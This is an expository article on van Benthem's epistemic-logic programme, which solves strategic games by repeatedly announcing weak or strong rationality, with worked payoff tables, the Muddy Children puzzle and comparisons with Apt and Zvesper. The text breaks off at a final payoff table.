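# Solving Games by Repeated Announcements of Rationality: Johan van Benthem's Programme in Epistemic Logic

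## The idea, and the game theory and logic it rests on

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Much of it concerns solution concepts, which are rules that pick out the outcomes of a game that rational players could reach. Many of these rules come with a procedure that removes the choices no sensible player would make, then repeats this on what remains until nothing more can be removed. In *Rational Dynamics and Epistemic Logic in Games*, the logician Johan van Benthem (2007) proposed treating such a procedure as a process of learning. The players announce, each in their own head, that they are rational, and this rules out some outcomes. The same announcement can then be informative again, so the players repeat it until it no longer changes anything. The outcomes that remain are the solution of the game.

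Readers need a little game theory and epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge) to follow the proposal. Van Benthem's running example introduces most of the game theory.

### The running game

Two players, A and E, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. A picks a row and E picks a column. Each cell shows what each player gets.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | A 2, E 3 | A 2, E 2 | A 1, E 1 |
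| e | A 0, E 2 | A 4, E 0 | A 1, E 0 |
| f | A 0, E 1 | A 1, E 4 | A 2, E 0 |

This is a strategic game, which consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's ranking of the outcomes, given by the numbers. An outcome is a strategy profile, meaning one action for every player, so this game has nine outcomes. Only comparisons between payoffs matter, because the analysis never adds or averages payoffs.

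Whatever A does, E gets more from action a than from c: 3 instead of 1 against d, 2 instead of 0 against e, and 1 instead of 0 against f. An action is strictly dominated if some other single action does better against everything the opponents may do. "Strictly" excludes ties, so b dominates c only weakly, because b does better against d and f but only equally well against e. Since a strictly dominates c, E never has a reason to play c, and we can remove column c.

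No other action in the full table is strictly dominated. A's action f is not dominated at first because it gives A 2 against c, where d and e give only 1. Once c is removed, d gives A more than f in both remaining columns, so f is strictly dominated. Removing f then makes b strictly dominated, because b's advantage for E was its payoff of 4 against f.

| Step | Action that goes | Comparison | Profiles left |
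|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E's c | a pays E 3, 2, 1; c pays 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| 2 | A's f | d pays A 2, 2; f pays 0, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | E's b | a pays E 3, 2; b pays 2, 0 | 2 |
| 4 | A's e | d pays A 2; e pays 0 | 1 |

The surviving profile, (d, a), is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A best response is an action that a player could not improve on, given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. Here d is A's best response to a, and a is E's best response to d. No other profile is an equilibrium. If E plays b, A's best response is e, but E would then do better with a. If E plays c, A's best response is f, but E would then do better with b.

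Deleting strictly dominated actions never removes a Nash equilibrium, because each action in an equilibrium is a best response to something the opponent may still do, so no other action does better against all of the opponent's remaining options. But the procedure can also leave many profiles that are not equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses a coordination game in which both players get 3 if they match in one way, 1 if they match in the other, and 0 if they fail to match. No action there dominates another, so all four profiles stay, although only two are equilibria. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, all four profiles stay and none is an equilibrium. Game theorists restore an equilibrium there by letting players randomise. Van Benthem leaves randomising out, so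 domination here always means domination by a single action.

The eliminations are easy to carry out, but justifying them requires assumptions about what the players know of one another. These assumptions quickly become more complex, as van Benthem illustrates with a passage from Ken Binmore's textbook *Fun and Games*. E drops c because E is rational. A drops f only when sure that E will drop c, so A has to know that E is rational. E drops b only when sure that A will drop f, so E has to know that A is rational and that A knows E is rational. Before dropping e, A has to know that E knows both of these things. Four deletions in a table of nine cells therefore require that "A knows that E knows that A knows that E is rational", and larger tables can require longer chains.

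### Knowledge as a range of possible worlds

Epistemic logic gives sentences of that kind an exact meaning. Its models consist of a set of possible worlds and, for each player, a relation linking the worlds that player cannot tell apart. *One is a Lonely Number* (van Benthem 2002), a lecture on the logic of communication, starts with a Batavian soldier in Rome who asks a citizen whether this is the road to the Colosseum. The model has two worlds, one where it is the road and one where it is not. The soldier's relation links them because his information fits both. The citizen knows the city, so the citizen's relation does not link them.

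A player knows something at a world when it holds at every world the player cannot tell apart from that one. In symbols, where M is the model, s a world in it, ⊨ means "makes true" and ~ᵢ is the relation for player i:

M, s ⊨ Kᵢφ if and only if M, t ⊨ φ for every world t with s ~ᵢ t.

Kᵢφ means "i knows that φ". By this rule, the soldier does not know whether this is the road, and the citizen does. Operators can also be nested. In both worlds the citizen knows which of the two is actual, so the soldier knows that the citizen knows the answer. This gives the soldier a good reason to ask.

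The dual of Kᵢ is ⟨i⟩, and ⟨i⟩φ is read "i thinks it possible that φ". It is true at a world when φ holds in at least one of the worlds i cannot tell apart from that world, which means that i does not know φ to be false. The analysis of games relies heavily on the dual because players who choose without seeing each other's choices can rarely know that an action is the best one, but can often think it possible.

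The relations in these models are equivalence relations, so each player's links divide the worlds into blocks with no links between them. It follows that whatever a player knows is true, and that players always know whether they know something. Players also know every logical consequence of what they know. No actual person meets this standard, so van Benthem asks readers of the lecture to understand "knowledge" only as what holds according to an agent's information.

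Common knowledge of φ requires more than everyone knowing φ. Everyone must also know that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. In a model, this endless list reduces to the condition that φ holds at every world reachable from the current one by a finite chain of links, whichever players the links belong to.

### Announcements that delete worlds

When the citizen answers "Yes", the soldier's information changes, so the model has to change too. A public announcement is a truthful statement that all players take in together. It deletes every world where the statement is false. The citizen's answer deletes the world where this is not the road. In the one world that remains, it is common knowledge between the two men that this is the road.

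Public announcement logic adds an operator for this step. The formula [P!]φ reads "after a truthful announcement of P, φ holds". Writing M|P for what is left of M once the worlds without P have gone, the truth clause is:

M, s ⊨ [P!]φ if and only if: if M, s ⊨ P, then M|P, s ⊨ φ.

Where P is false nobody can truthfully announce it, and the formula then counts as true by default.

Deletion leaves plain facts alone. The road leads where it led before. Statements about knowledge are different, because their truth at one world depends on which other worlds are present, and so they can switch from true to false or back when the model shrinks. A group of laws called reduction axioms keeps track of this. The one for knowledge is

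[P!]Kᵢφ ↔ (P → Kᵢ[P!]φ).

By this axiom, player i will know φ after the announcement of P exactly when, supposing P is true, i already knows that φ would hold after the announcement. For example, the soldier will know that this is the road once he has truthfully been told so, because he already knows, trivially, that this is the road after any truthful announcement that it is. Similar laws cover negation, conjunction and, if the notion is made slightly richer, common knowledge. Applying these laws repeatedly moves the announcement inwards until it applies only to plain facts, so any question about what players will know later becomes a question about what they know now. The logic goes back to Jan Plaza's *Logics of Public Communications* of 1989; van Benthem credits its complete set of axioms to Plaza and to Jelle Gerbrandy's dissertation of 1999.

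What people hear in public usually becomes common knowledge among them, but not always. Suppose the citizen says, "This is the road, but you don't know it." The statement is true when he says it, but it deletes the world where this is not the road. The soldier then knows that this is the road, so the statement has become false. The example looks like a trick of wording, and in conversation the citizen would have left out the second half. In the puzzle of the Muddy Children, the same effect appears without odd phrasing, and there it helps the people involved.

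### The Muddy Children

Three children have been playing outside, and two of them have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other two faces but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is dirty." He then asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is dirty. The children answer truthfully and all at once, and he asks again.

Each world is a string of three letters, D for dirty or C for clean, for children 1, 2 and 3 in that order. There are eight worlds, from DDD to CCC, and the actual world is DDC. Each child's links join the pairs of worlds that differ only in that child's face.

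Before the father speaks, every child can already see a muddy face, but the children don't have common knowledge that someone is dirty. Child 1 cannot tell DDC from CDC. In CDC, child 2 would see two clean faces and could not tell that world from CCC. So child 1 thinks it possible that child 2 thinks it possible that nobody is dirty. The father's statement rules out CCC, leaving seven worlds.

Now all three children say that they do not know. This would be false at DCC, because child 1 would see two clean faces and, with CCC gone, would know that its own face is dirty. The announcement therefore eliminates DCC and, for the same reason, CDC and CCD, which leaves DDD, CDD, DCD and DDC.

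At DDC the remark has changed what two of the children know. Child 1 could not tell DDC from CDC, but the remark ruled out CDC, so child 1 now knows. Child 2 knows too, because the remark also ruled out DCC. Child 3 still cannot tell DDC from DDD. When the father asks again, children 1 and 2 say they know and child 3 does not. DDC is the only world that fits those answers, so child 3 learns from the other two that their own face is clean.

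The number of worlds falls from 8 to 7, then to 4, then to 1. The drop from 7 to 4 comes purely from the children hearing one another admit ignorance. With more muddy children, they would hear the same admission several times, and each repetition would rule out more worlds. After the father has spoken, the first round of "nobody knows" deletes the worlds with one muddy child, the next round deletes those with two, and so on. With k muddy children, everyone is ignorant for k − 1 rounds, and in round k the muddy ones say that they know. (Van Benthem's article counts k rounds of ignorance, which is one too many, since two muddy children already answer differently in the second round.) The children also have to answer simultaneously. If they spoke in turn, their answers would lead to different models, and they might not all learn whether they are muddy.

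The father's announcement matters as much as the repetition. Without it, the children stay in the model with eight worlds, where every child is ignorant at every world. Announcing their ignorance then deletes no worlds, however many times they repeat it.

### Repeating a statement to its limit

Van Benthem extends the puzzle's repeated announcements to any statement φ and any model M. Announcing φ in M leaves the model M|φ, where φ is announced again, and so on. Each announcement either deletes at least one world or changes nothing, so in a finite model the series eventually stops changing. The announcement limit, written #(φ, M), is the first model in the series that a further announcement of φ leaves unchanged.

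If the limit contains any worlds, φ is true at all of them and is therefore common knowledge there, and van Benthem calls φ self-fulfilling in M. If the limit is empty, he calls φ self-refuting in M. "This is the road to the Colosseum" is self-fulfilling in the soldier's model, where one announcement makes it common knowledge. "This is the road, but you don't know it" is self-refuting because the first announcement leaves only a world where the sentence is false, and a second would delete that world.

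"None of us knows whether they are dirty" is self-refuting in the model with seven worlds: announcing it repeatedly eventually leaves no worlds. The puzzle itself ends with one world, because the children stop saying "I do not know" when it stops being true. Van Benthem writes their behaviour as a loop with a test: while you do not know your status, say so. The announcement limit has no such test, since it is the result of making the same statement for ever, whichever world is actual.

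| Stage | What the children actually say at DDC | "None of us knows", repeated for ever |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 worlds | 8 worlds |
| After the father speaks | 7 worlds | 7 worlds |
| After the first answers | 4 worlds | 4 worlds |
| After the second answers | 1 world: DDC | 1 world: DDD |
| After one more repetition | – | 0 worlds |

Both columns are reduced to a single world at the same stage, but the worlds are different. Of the four worlds with two or more dirty children, DDD is the only one where every child is still ignorant, so a second announcement of general ignorance keeps DDD and deletes the other three, including DDC, the actual world. Once only DDD remains, each child knows that they are dirty, so a further announcement of ignorance deletes DDD too.

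Whether a statement is self-fulfilling or self-refuting also depends on the model in which the repetition starts. In the model with eight worlds, before the father has spoken, general ignorance holds in every world, so announcing it changes nothing and the statement is self-fulfilling. Once the father's announcement deletes the world CCC, the statement becomes self-refuting. Van Benthem's weak and strong statements of rationality for games are self-fulfilling when the players start from the full table of a finite game, so the repetition ends with some profiles remaining.

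### Common knowledge as something players acquire

In both the puzzle and the elimination procedure, each deletion makes a further one possible. The number of worlds in the puzzle falls from 8 to 7, 4 and then 1, and the number of profiles in the game falls from 9 to 6, 4, 2 and then 1. Van Benthem builds on this similarity by treating the profiles as possible worlds and looking for a statement about rationality whose repeated announcement deletes the same profiles as the procedure.

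Logicians and game theorists had connected solution concepts with knowledge well before van Benthem's programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemic game theory emerged as a research programme in the 1980s, partly out of dissatisfaction with attempts to choose the best of a game's Nash equilibria by intuition. Researchers in the field build a model in which each world specifies what every player does and what every player knows or believes. They then mark the worlds where the players are rational and work out which strategy profiles occur where rationality is common knowledge or common belief.

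A player is rational if they never choose an action when another would give them a higher payoff at every world they think possible. If it is common knowledge at some world in the running game that both players are rational, then E does not play c at any world reachable from it by the players' links. These include all the worlds A thinks possible, so A knows that E will play a or b, and never plays f. E then knows that A will play d or e, and never plays b. That leaves a for E, and A responds with d. So the players choose (d, a) at any world where their rationality is common knowledge.

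These are the same four eliminations, now steps in a proof about a model that never changes. The proof assumes common knowledge of rationality and does not show how players who lack it could acquire it. Players normally start without it. If the nine profiles are nine worlds and each player knows only their own action, then at (d, a) player A cannot rule out that E is playing c, which would be irrational for E. So A does not know that E is rational, and the players therefore lack common knowledge of rationality.

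Van Benthem starts from that model and asks which acts of learning would change it. If the players learn that E is rational, they can eliminate column c. Learning that A is rational then eliminates row f, and two further announcements leave only (d, a), a model in which the rationality of both players is common knowledge. The older analysis assumed this common knowledge from the start, whereas here it results from the last announcement. Van Benthem compares this with physics, where one understands an equilibrium only through the forces that lead to it.

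Solving a game by repeated announcements still requires assumptions. Each announcement must be true, so the players must in fact be rational at the profile they are playing, and must remain so by the standards of each smaller model. It must also be public, so all the players must take it in and rely on the others to do the same. This is a substantial assumption, since the conversation happens only in their heads. The approach also describes the intermediate stages of solving a game and raises new questions. One can look for the statement whose repeated announcement produces a known procedure. Any statement that players could truthfully repeat also defines a procedure, whether or not game theorists have studied it.

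The idea circulated for some years before it appeared in a journal. Van Benthem spoke on "Rational Dynamics" at a workshop in Liverpool in 2002, and *One is a Lonely Number*, from December of that year, already describes two players repeatedly announcing their rationality. The journal article cites its own first version as a 2002 report of the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) in Amsterdam, though the institute's repository files the report under 2003. A revised version is dated February 2006. Because the work circulated early, Anuj Dawar, Erich Grädel and Stephan Kreutzer could publish an answer to one of the article's questions in 2004, three years before the article itself appeared.

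*International Game Theory Review* published the article in 2007 (volume 9, pages 13 to 45) and an *Erratum* (2007) later that year (pages 377 to 409). The journal seems to have reprinted the whole article, since both run to 33 pages and van Benthem's *Publications* page lists the second as an "erratum reprint". By 2011, the repeated announcement of rationality had become one example in a larger project. In *Toward a Theory of Play*, van Benthem, Pacuit and Roy (2011) set out to describe games through everything that changes during play, including the players' beliefs, preferences and strategies.

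## Building the model and stating rationality in it

To solve the running game by announcements, one first needs a model of what A and E know before either has announced anything. Van Benthem gets this model by reading the payoff table itself as a set of possible worlds. Each of the nine strategy profiles is a world, and a player's relation links two worlds exactly when the player's own action is the same in both. Writing s(i) for the action of player i in profile s:

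s ~ᵢ t if and only if s(i) = t(i).

The result is the full game model of the game. In it, players know their own action and nothing about anyone else's.

### Nine worlds and who confuses them

A picks the row, so A cannot tell the worlds in a row apart. At (d, a), A considers (d, a), (d, b) and (d, c) possible. E picks the column, so at the same world E considers (d, a), (e, a) and (f, a) possible.

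The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) gives a second reading of the table alongside this one. A row lists everything E might do given A's choice, while a column lists everything A could have chosen given E's. Van Benthem and colleagues treat the column as a separate relation for A and call it "action freedom". With two players, one player's freedom relation links the same cells as the other's ignorance relation. To judge whether A has chosen well, one needs the column to compare d with e and f, and the row because A does not know which column is the actual one.

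Any world can be reached from any other in at most two steps, one along a row and one along a column. A therefore knows that E knows φ only if φ is true at all nine worlds, and in a two-player full game model φ is common knowledge exactly when it is true at every world. E's rationality fails in column c, so it is not common knowledge at any world.

Announcements delete cells from a full game model, and van Benthem calls what remains a general game model. If a cell is missing, the players have common knowledge that its profile will not occur. Irregular gaps can make the players' choices depend on each other. If only (d, a) and (e, b) remain, for example, A can switch from d to e only if E switches from a to b.

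Allowing gaps makes the logic simpler. Van Benthem shows that every epistemic model of the kind used here has a corresponding general game model in which the same epistemic sentences are true, so the logic of general game models is the ordinary logic of knowledge for several agents. But if the language can express common knowledge, no algorithm can decide which sentences hold in all full game models, which are complete grids and may be infinite. In 2007 he left open whether an algorithm exists for finite full game models.

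### Marking the best responses

So far the model contains no payoffs. Van Benthem adds them through one basic fact per player. Let s(i/x) be the profile that is like s except that player i plays x, and let ≤ᵢ mean "is no better for i than". Then

M, s ⊨ Bᵢ if and only if s(i/x) ≤ᵢ s for every action x that i has in the original game.

B_i holds at s exactly when i's action at s is a best response to what the others do there. To find B_A in the running game, we compare A's payoffs down each column. They are 2, 0, 0 in column a, so d is best; 2, 4, 1 in column b, so e is best; and 1, 1, 2 in column c, so f is best. For B_E we compare E's payoffs along each row: 3, 2, 1 for d; 2, 0, 0 for e; and 1, 4, 0 for f.

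| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | B_A, B_E | – | – |
| e | B_E | B_A | – |
| f | – | B_E | B_A |

Every column of a finite full game model has at least one B_A and every row at least one B_E, because a finite list of payoffs has a highest entry. A cell with both is a Nash equilibrium, and here only (d, a) has both. Since the definition of Bᵢ refers to the original game, deleting other worlds does not affect whether Bᵢ holds at a world, just as it does not affect whether the road leads to the Colosseum.

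A single announcement that both players are choosing best responses would leave only (d, a) and solve the game. In matching pennies, the same announcement would leave no worlds. But van Benthem normally lets players announce only what they know to be true, and neither player knows that both are choosing best responses. E's action a is a best response to d and e but not to f, so E, who cannot rule out f, does not know that a is best. Action b is a best response only to f, and c is never a best response. K_E B_E is therefore false at all nine worlds, although B_E is true at three of them. K_A B_A is also false at every world, since each row contains one world where B_A is true and two where it is false.

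A player can truthfully say "I know that I am playing my best action" only if that action is best whatever the others do. No player in this model has such an action, so nobody can truthfully say this anywhere in it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players have such an action, because each gains by betraying the other no matter what the other does. But in that game neither player has to think about what the other knows.

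A and E can always truthfully announce the actions they have chosen. Van Benthem dismisses this as being like solving a card game by telling everyone your hand. He looks instead for a generic sentence that mentions best responses and rationality but no particular action, so that players can use the same words in every game.

### The moment of decision

Players could announce their choices because the model has each of them know their own choice from the start, which is odd, since A and E are supposed to be working out what to do. Suppose A has settled on f, and E's announcement then rules out column c, which makes f strictly dominated. A person who was still deliberating would switch from f to d. In the model, A's next announcement deletes the worlds where A plays f, and no operation changes A's choice from f to d.

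Van Benthem replies that the model describes the moment of decision, for players who have all the relevant evidence. He grants that a more genuine process of deliberation would require richer models, in which players can also be ignorant of other features. Much of epistemic game theory also starts at this moment, because it is then straightforward to ask whether a choice is rational given what the player expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject calls this the *ex interim* stage, when players have decided but have not learned what the others chose. It falls between the *ex ante* stage, before anyone has decided, and the *ex post* stage, when all the choices are out in the open. The decision need not be final, and the entry notes that this raises the question of how players should react on learning that their own choice was not rational.

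The reply works for the static part of the analysis, because testing choices requires a set of choices, and the nine worlds provide one. It does not cover how a player switches from one choice to another, which the model leaves out.

 It does not extend to how a player gives up one choice for another, which the model leaves out.

### Why the model needs every profile

Epistemic game theorists often use models whose worlds are abstract states, each labelled with a profile, so several states may carry the same profile and some profiles may be missing. In *Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, Apt and Zvesper (2010) use a small example to explain why van Benthem's less flexible models suit his purpose better. The first player chooses U or D, the second chooses L or R, and the model has two worlds, (U, L) and (D, R). The first player makes an announcement true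 only at (U, L), and the second makes one true only at (D, R).

Eliminating the actions these announcements rule out, D and L, leaves a game with the single profile (U, R). But making both announcements in the model deletes every world, because no world makes both true. The model never contained (U, R), the profile that should have survived. The problem is that deleting worlds does not give the same result here as deleting actions. Announcements as such are not at fault, since two statements that cannot both be true cannot both be truthful.

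Apt and Zvesper keep them together with two restrictions. The model has to contain every profile of the current game, and a player's announcement has to amount to saying "I will play one of these actions." In a two-player table, A's announcement then keeps some complete rows, and E's keeps some complete columns. The smaller table that remains has no gaps. It is the full game model of the reduced game, so the next round starts from the same kind of model.

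The best-response facts show why the restriction on announcements is needed. Announcing B_A in the running game would remove six of the nine profiles, leaving (d, a), (e, b) and (f, c). Every row and every column would still be represented, so no action would be eliminated. A usable statement of rationality must therefore be true or false of a player's action regardless of what the other player does.

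### Weak and strong rationality

Players who cannot know that their action is best may still know that no other action is sure to be better. Van Benthem turns this into weak rationality, WR. For each alternative action, the player thinks it possible that the current action is at least as good:

Player i is weakly rational at a world s if, for every alternative action x, i considers possible some world where switching to x would leave i no better off. Formally, M, s ⊨ WRᵢ if and only if for every alternative x there is a world t with s ~ᵢ t and t(i/x) ≤ᵢ t. Here s ~ᵢ t means that i cannot distinguish s from t, t(i/x) is the strategy profile t with i's action replaced by x, and ≤ᵢ is i's preference order.

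Strong rationality, SR, uses the same ingredients in the opposite order. The player thinks it possible that the current action is at least as good as all the alternatives at once:

M, s ⊨ SRᵢ if and only if there is a world t with s ~ᵢ t such that t(i/x) ≤ᵢ t for every alternative x.

WR allows the world t to vary with the alternative, while SR requires a single world that works for all alternatives. Van Benthem says that weakly rational players are no fools, while strongly rational players can reasonably hope they are being clever. In WR, the alternatives x are the actions still present in the current model, while in SR they are all the actions of the original game. SRᵢ is therefore equivalent to ⟨i⟩Bᵢ, "i thinks it possible that i's action is a best response".

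In a full game model, WRᵢ fails exactly where i's action is strictly dominated, and SRᵢ fails where the action is not a best response to anything the opponents may do. In the running game, both conditions fail for E in column c and nowhere else, so both hold for both players at the six worlds in columns a and b. A is strongly rational everywhere because each of A's rows contains a B_A, and E is strongly rational in columns a and b because each contains a B_E.

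SR implies WR. If at some world t the current action is at least as good as every alternative, then t also serves for each alternative taken separately, and the alternatives still in the model are among those of the original game. Van Benthem shows that the converse fails with this game:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | A 1, E 2 | A 1, E 0 | A 1, E 1 |
| e | A 0, E 0 | A 0, E 2 | A 2, E 1 |

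E gets 1 from action c in either row. Action c beats a if A plays e, and it beats b if A plays d, so neither alternative dominates it and E is weakly rational in choosing it. But a is the best response to d and b is the best response to e, so c is never a best response and SR_E is false in column c.

Whether SR is right to reject c depends on the sizes of the payoffs, but van Benthem's analysis uses only their order. Action c guarantees E a payoff of 1, while a and b each risk 0. If c gave E 1.5 in each row instead, the order of the payoffs would be unchanged, so WR would still accept c and SR would still reject it. Yet if E thought A's two actions equally likely, a and b would each give 1 on average, and c would be the better choice. If c gave 0.5, WR and SR would again treat it the same way, but no probabilities could justify choosing it, and tossing a coin between a and b would do better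 on average against both d and e. So SR is too strict in the first case, and WR is too lenient in the second. As van Benthem mentions, David Pearce proved that the two approaches give the same results in models rich enough to include randomised choices. Apt and Zvesper (2007), in *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, accordingly let a player's belief about the opponents be either a single combination of actions or, in finite games, a probability distribution over them.

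In another respect SR is a weak condition, because it judges a choice by what the player could not rule out and not by the outcome. In the Stag Hunt, a game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to ideas of David Hume, each of two players hunts either hare or stag. Hunting hare yields 1 whatever the other player does. Hunting stag yields 2 if both hunt it and 0 otherwise. If A hunts stag while E hunts hare, A gets 0 but is still strongly rational, because stag is the best response to stag and A could not rule out that E would choose it. SR holds for both players in all four cells.

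### Why players know that they are rational

WR and SR avoid the problem that made "my action is best" impossible to announce. Suppose SR_E is true at some world. Then B_E is true at some world in E's current column. At every world in that column, E considers exactly the worlds in the column possible, so SR_E is true throughout the column and E knows it. This follows a general law in the logic of knowledge that if a player thinks φ possible, the player knows that they think φ possible.

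The same argument works for WR with one extra step, because WR quantifies over alternatives to the player's current action. That action is the same in every world the player thinks possible, so the list of alternatives is too. In a full game model, then, WR_E and SR_E are each either true throughout a column or false throughout it, and the same holds for WR_A and SR_A along rows. All four are declarations of the kind that Apt and Zvesper require.

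### Following best responses round a loop

Van Benthem proves that every finite full game model has worlds where SR, and hence WR, holds for all players. This matters because a statement that is true in no world would be useless, even if players knew it whenever it was true. The proof follows the players' best responses from cell to cell.

From any world, E switches to a best response to A's action, then A switches to a best response to E's new action, and they keep alternating. A player who already has a best response does not switch. After E's switch, B_E is true. When A switches next, E's action does not change, so E cannot tell the new world from the previous one, where B_E was true. The new world therefore satisfies ⟨E⟩B_E. It also satisfies B_A, and so ⟨A⟩B_A, because a player always thinks the actual world possible. From this point on, every world in the sequence satisfies SR for both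 players.

In the running game, suppose a sequence of best responses starts at (f, c), where f is already A's best response to c. E's best response to f is b, which leads to (f, b). A answers b with e, E answers e with a, and A answers a with d. At (d, a) neither player has a reason to switch, so the sequence stays there.

In a finite game, the sequence must eventually return to a world it has already visited with the same player to move, after which it loops. A Nash equilibrium is a loop of one world. Matching pennies has a loop of four worlds. The player who wants the coins to match turns their coin over, then the other player turns theirs, and so on through all four. Both players are strongly rational at each of these worlds, although none is a Nash equilibrium.

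Two switches would have been enough to show that a world with SR exists. The loop matters because announcements can delete the worlds that SR depends on. At (f, b), for example, A is strongly rational only because of (f, c), the one world in row f where f is a best response. The first announcement of E's rationality deletes (f, c), and SR_A then fails at (f, b). When a world is on a loop, the worlds that make SR true there are on the loop too, so they all survive however often the players repeat the announcement.

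The argument also works for three or more players, who take turns switching actions. A player's action stays the same until that player's next turn, so until then the player cannot rule out the world where that action was a best response. But the model must be finite. Van Benthem describes an infinite grid whose best responses climb diagonally and never return.

### Which alternatives count

Suppose that only the world (f, a) of the running game is left. A gets 0 there but would have got 2 by playing d. SR_A is false, because B_A compares f with every action of the original game, including d. WR_A is true, because the model contains no alternative to compare f with. Apt and Zvesper call a comparison with all the actions of the original game global, and a comparison with only the remaining actions local. Van Benthem makes the same distinction between absolute best response, Bᵢ, and a relative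 version, Bᵢ*, which considers only profiles in the current model. When (f, a) is the only world, B_A is false and B_A* is true.

Relative best responses exist in every finite general game model, because among the cells that remain in a column, at least one is as good for A as any other. Van Benthem uses this to show that every such model has worlds where WR holds for all players, though not every such model has worlds where SR does. His proof counts an alternative at a world only if the resulting profile is still in the model, which matters when the table has gaps. Suppose, in the earlier example with worlds (U, L) and (D, R), that D always gives one player a higher payoff than U, and L always gives the other a higher payoff than R. If every action that occurs anywhere in the model counted as an alternative, the player choosing U would fail WR at (U, L) and the player choosing R would fail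 it at (D, R), so neither world would satisfy WR for both players. In a full game model the two readings agree, because every alternative leads to a profile that is present.

For strict dominance and best response, global comparison has the advantage that it never readmits a rejected action. In their earlier paper, Apt and Zvesper call a property monotonic if an action that has it in a small table also has it in every larger one. "No action of the original game strictly dominates this one" is monotonic, since additional actions by the opponents can only give the action more chances to do well. The local version is not monotonic, because nothing dominates f in a table with only row f and columns a and b, but adding row d makes f strictly dominated. For weak dominance, even the global version is not monotonic, because two actions may tie against everything in the small table but differ against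 an opponent's action that appears only in the larger one. An action that is weakly dominated in the larger table can therefore become acceptable again when the table shrinks.

The choice between local and global properties matters for what players can conclude from their own information. Apt and Zvesper distinguish announcing that one's action is optimal in the current game from announcing that one is rational. For rationality, they evaluate the action in the part of the game that the player considers relevant, given what the player knows. In a full game model, this part contains all the opponents' remaining actions but only one of the player's own. Suppose column c has been removed and A plays f. A's knowledge then leaves a table with the single row f and columns a and b. No action of A's in that table is better than f, because f is the only one. The same holds for every other action of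 either player. When players judge themselves by a local property, their announcements are therefore true everywhere and delete nothing, so the "solution" is the entire game.

Apt and Zvesper rule this out with a condition they call A, which is unrelated to the player. It requires that the verdict on an action should not depend on which of the player's own actions are still in the table:

φᵢ(sᵢ, (Gᵢ, G₋ᵢ)) ↔ φᵢ(sᵢ, (G′ᵢ, G₋ᵢ)).

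Here φᵢ is player i's standard of optimality, sᵢ the action being judged, Gᵢ and G′ᵢ two sets of actions for i, and G₋ᵢ the actions left to the opponents. Under this condition, announcing rationality deletes exactly what announcing optimality deletes, even though the player's information contains only one action of their own. The global versions of strict dominance, weak dominance and best response all satisfy it. With the global version, A compares f with d despite knowing that A is not playing d, and f fails.

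This result does not undermine WR, even though WR takes its alternatives only from the current model. WR compares actions at the worlds t that the player thinks possible, but it takes the alternatives from the whole current model, along the relation that van Benthem and colleagues call action freedom. For A at f, with column c gone, the opponent's possible actions are a and b, and the alternatives are d and e. Since d has a higher payoff than f in both columns, WR_A is false at f, and announcing it deletes row f. In Apt and Zvesper's terms, announcing WR in a full game model amounts to announcing local optimality in the current game, and they need no condition for announcements of optimality.

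They read van Benthem's theorem about WR as a case of global strict dominance. His definition is local, although according to a footnote a global variant would work similarly. For finite games that start from the full table, both versions delete the same actions. Suppose that an action x, deleted earlier, would do better than a surviving action y in every remaining column. When x was deleted, some other action did better than x in every column then present, including all those that remain, so it also does better than y. If that action has been deleted too, a still better one can replace it in the argument, and in a finite game this chain must end at an action still in the table. With infinitely many actions, the chain need not end.

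## Announcing rationality until nothing changes

WR and SR are statements that A and E can truthfully make without naming an action. Van Benthem places the two players at the actual world, the profile they have chosen, and lets them repeat such a statement for as long as it stays true there. He calls the conversation virtual because each player goes through it alone. It takes place in "reflection time", whereas the Muddy Children answer their father in real time.

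A can also work out E's part of the conversation, because the wording never changes and both players know the payoff table. A needs only E's payoffs to determine which worlds E's announcement would delete, but cannot tell from them whether the announcement is true. When a muddy child says "I don't know", this depends on the faces that child sees, and the others learn from hearing it. E does not actually say anything, so A assumes that E is rational and would make the announcement. Apt and Zvesper point out that such announcements have no strategic element. The players follow a protocol and cannot deviate from it, so A need not consider whether E would gain by lying.

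How long the players can keep truthfully announcing their rationality still depends on the actual world. Suppose that in the running game they have chosen (f, a). Both are weakly rational there at first, and their announcement deletes column c. A's f is then strictly dominated, so A can no longer truthfully say "I am weakly rational", and the announcements stop with six worlds left. At (e, a) they last two rounds longer. The players can go on for ever only at (d, a). Van Benthem therefore reads the announcement limit as the set of worlds that could have been actual while the statement stayed true at every stage.

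### Weak rationality and strict dominance

The first result is that if the players start from a finite full game model and announce WR until nothing changes, the remaining worlds are exactly the profiles that survive the iterated deletion of strictly dominated actions.

The proof compares the two procedures round by round. In a full game model, WR fails exactly in the strictly dominated rows and columns. Announcing WR therefore deletes those rows and columns and leaves the full game model of the smaller table, where the same reasoning applies. After any number of rounds, the worlds in the model are the profiles in the reduced table. The two procedures stop together because announcing WR changes nothing exactly when no strictly dominated action is left. The limit is never empty, since every finite general game model has worlds where WR holds for both players.

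Van Benthem has the players make their announcements in turn, whereas the proof above has them do so at the same time. In the running game, both versions produce the same models, since only one player's announcement deletes anything in each round. He calls the theorem mathematically elementary and says it largely restates what was already known. But the same method of repeated announcement can now be applied to other statements.

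### A game where strong rationality deletes more

If the players of the running game announce SR instead of WR, they pass through the same models and end at (d, a). Van Benthem changes some of the payoffs to separate the two statements:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | A 2, E 3 | A 1, E 0 | A 1, E 1 |
| e | A 0, E 0 | A 4, E 2 | A 1, E 1 |
| f | A 3, E 1 | A 1, E 2 | A 2, E 1 |

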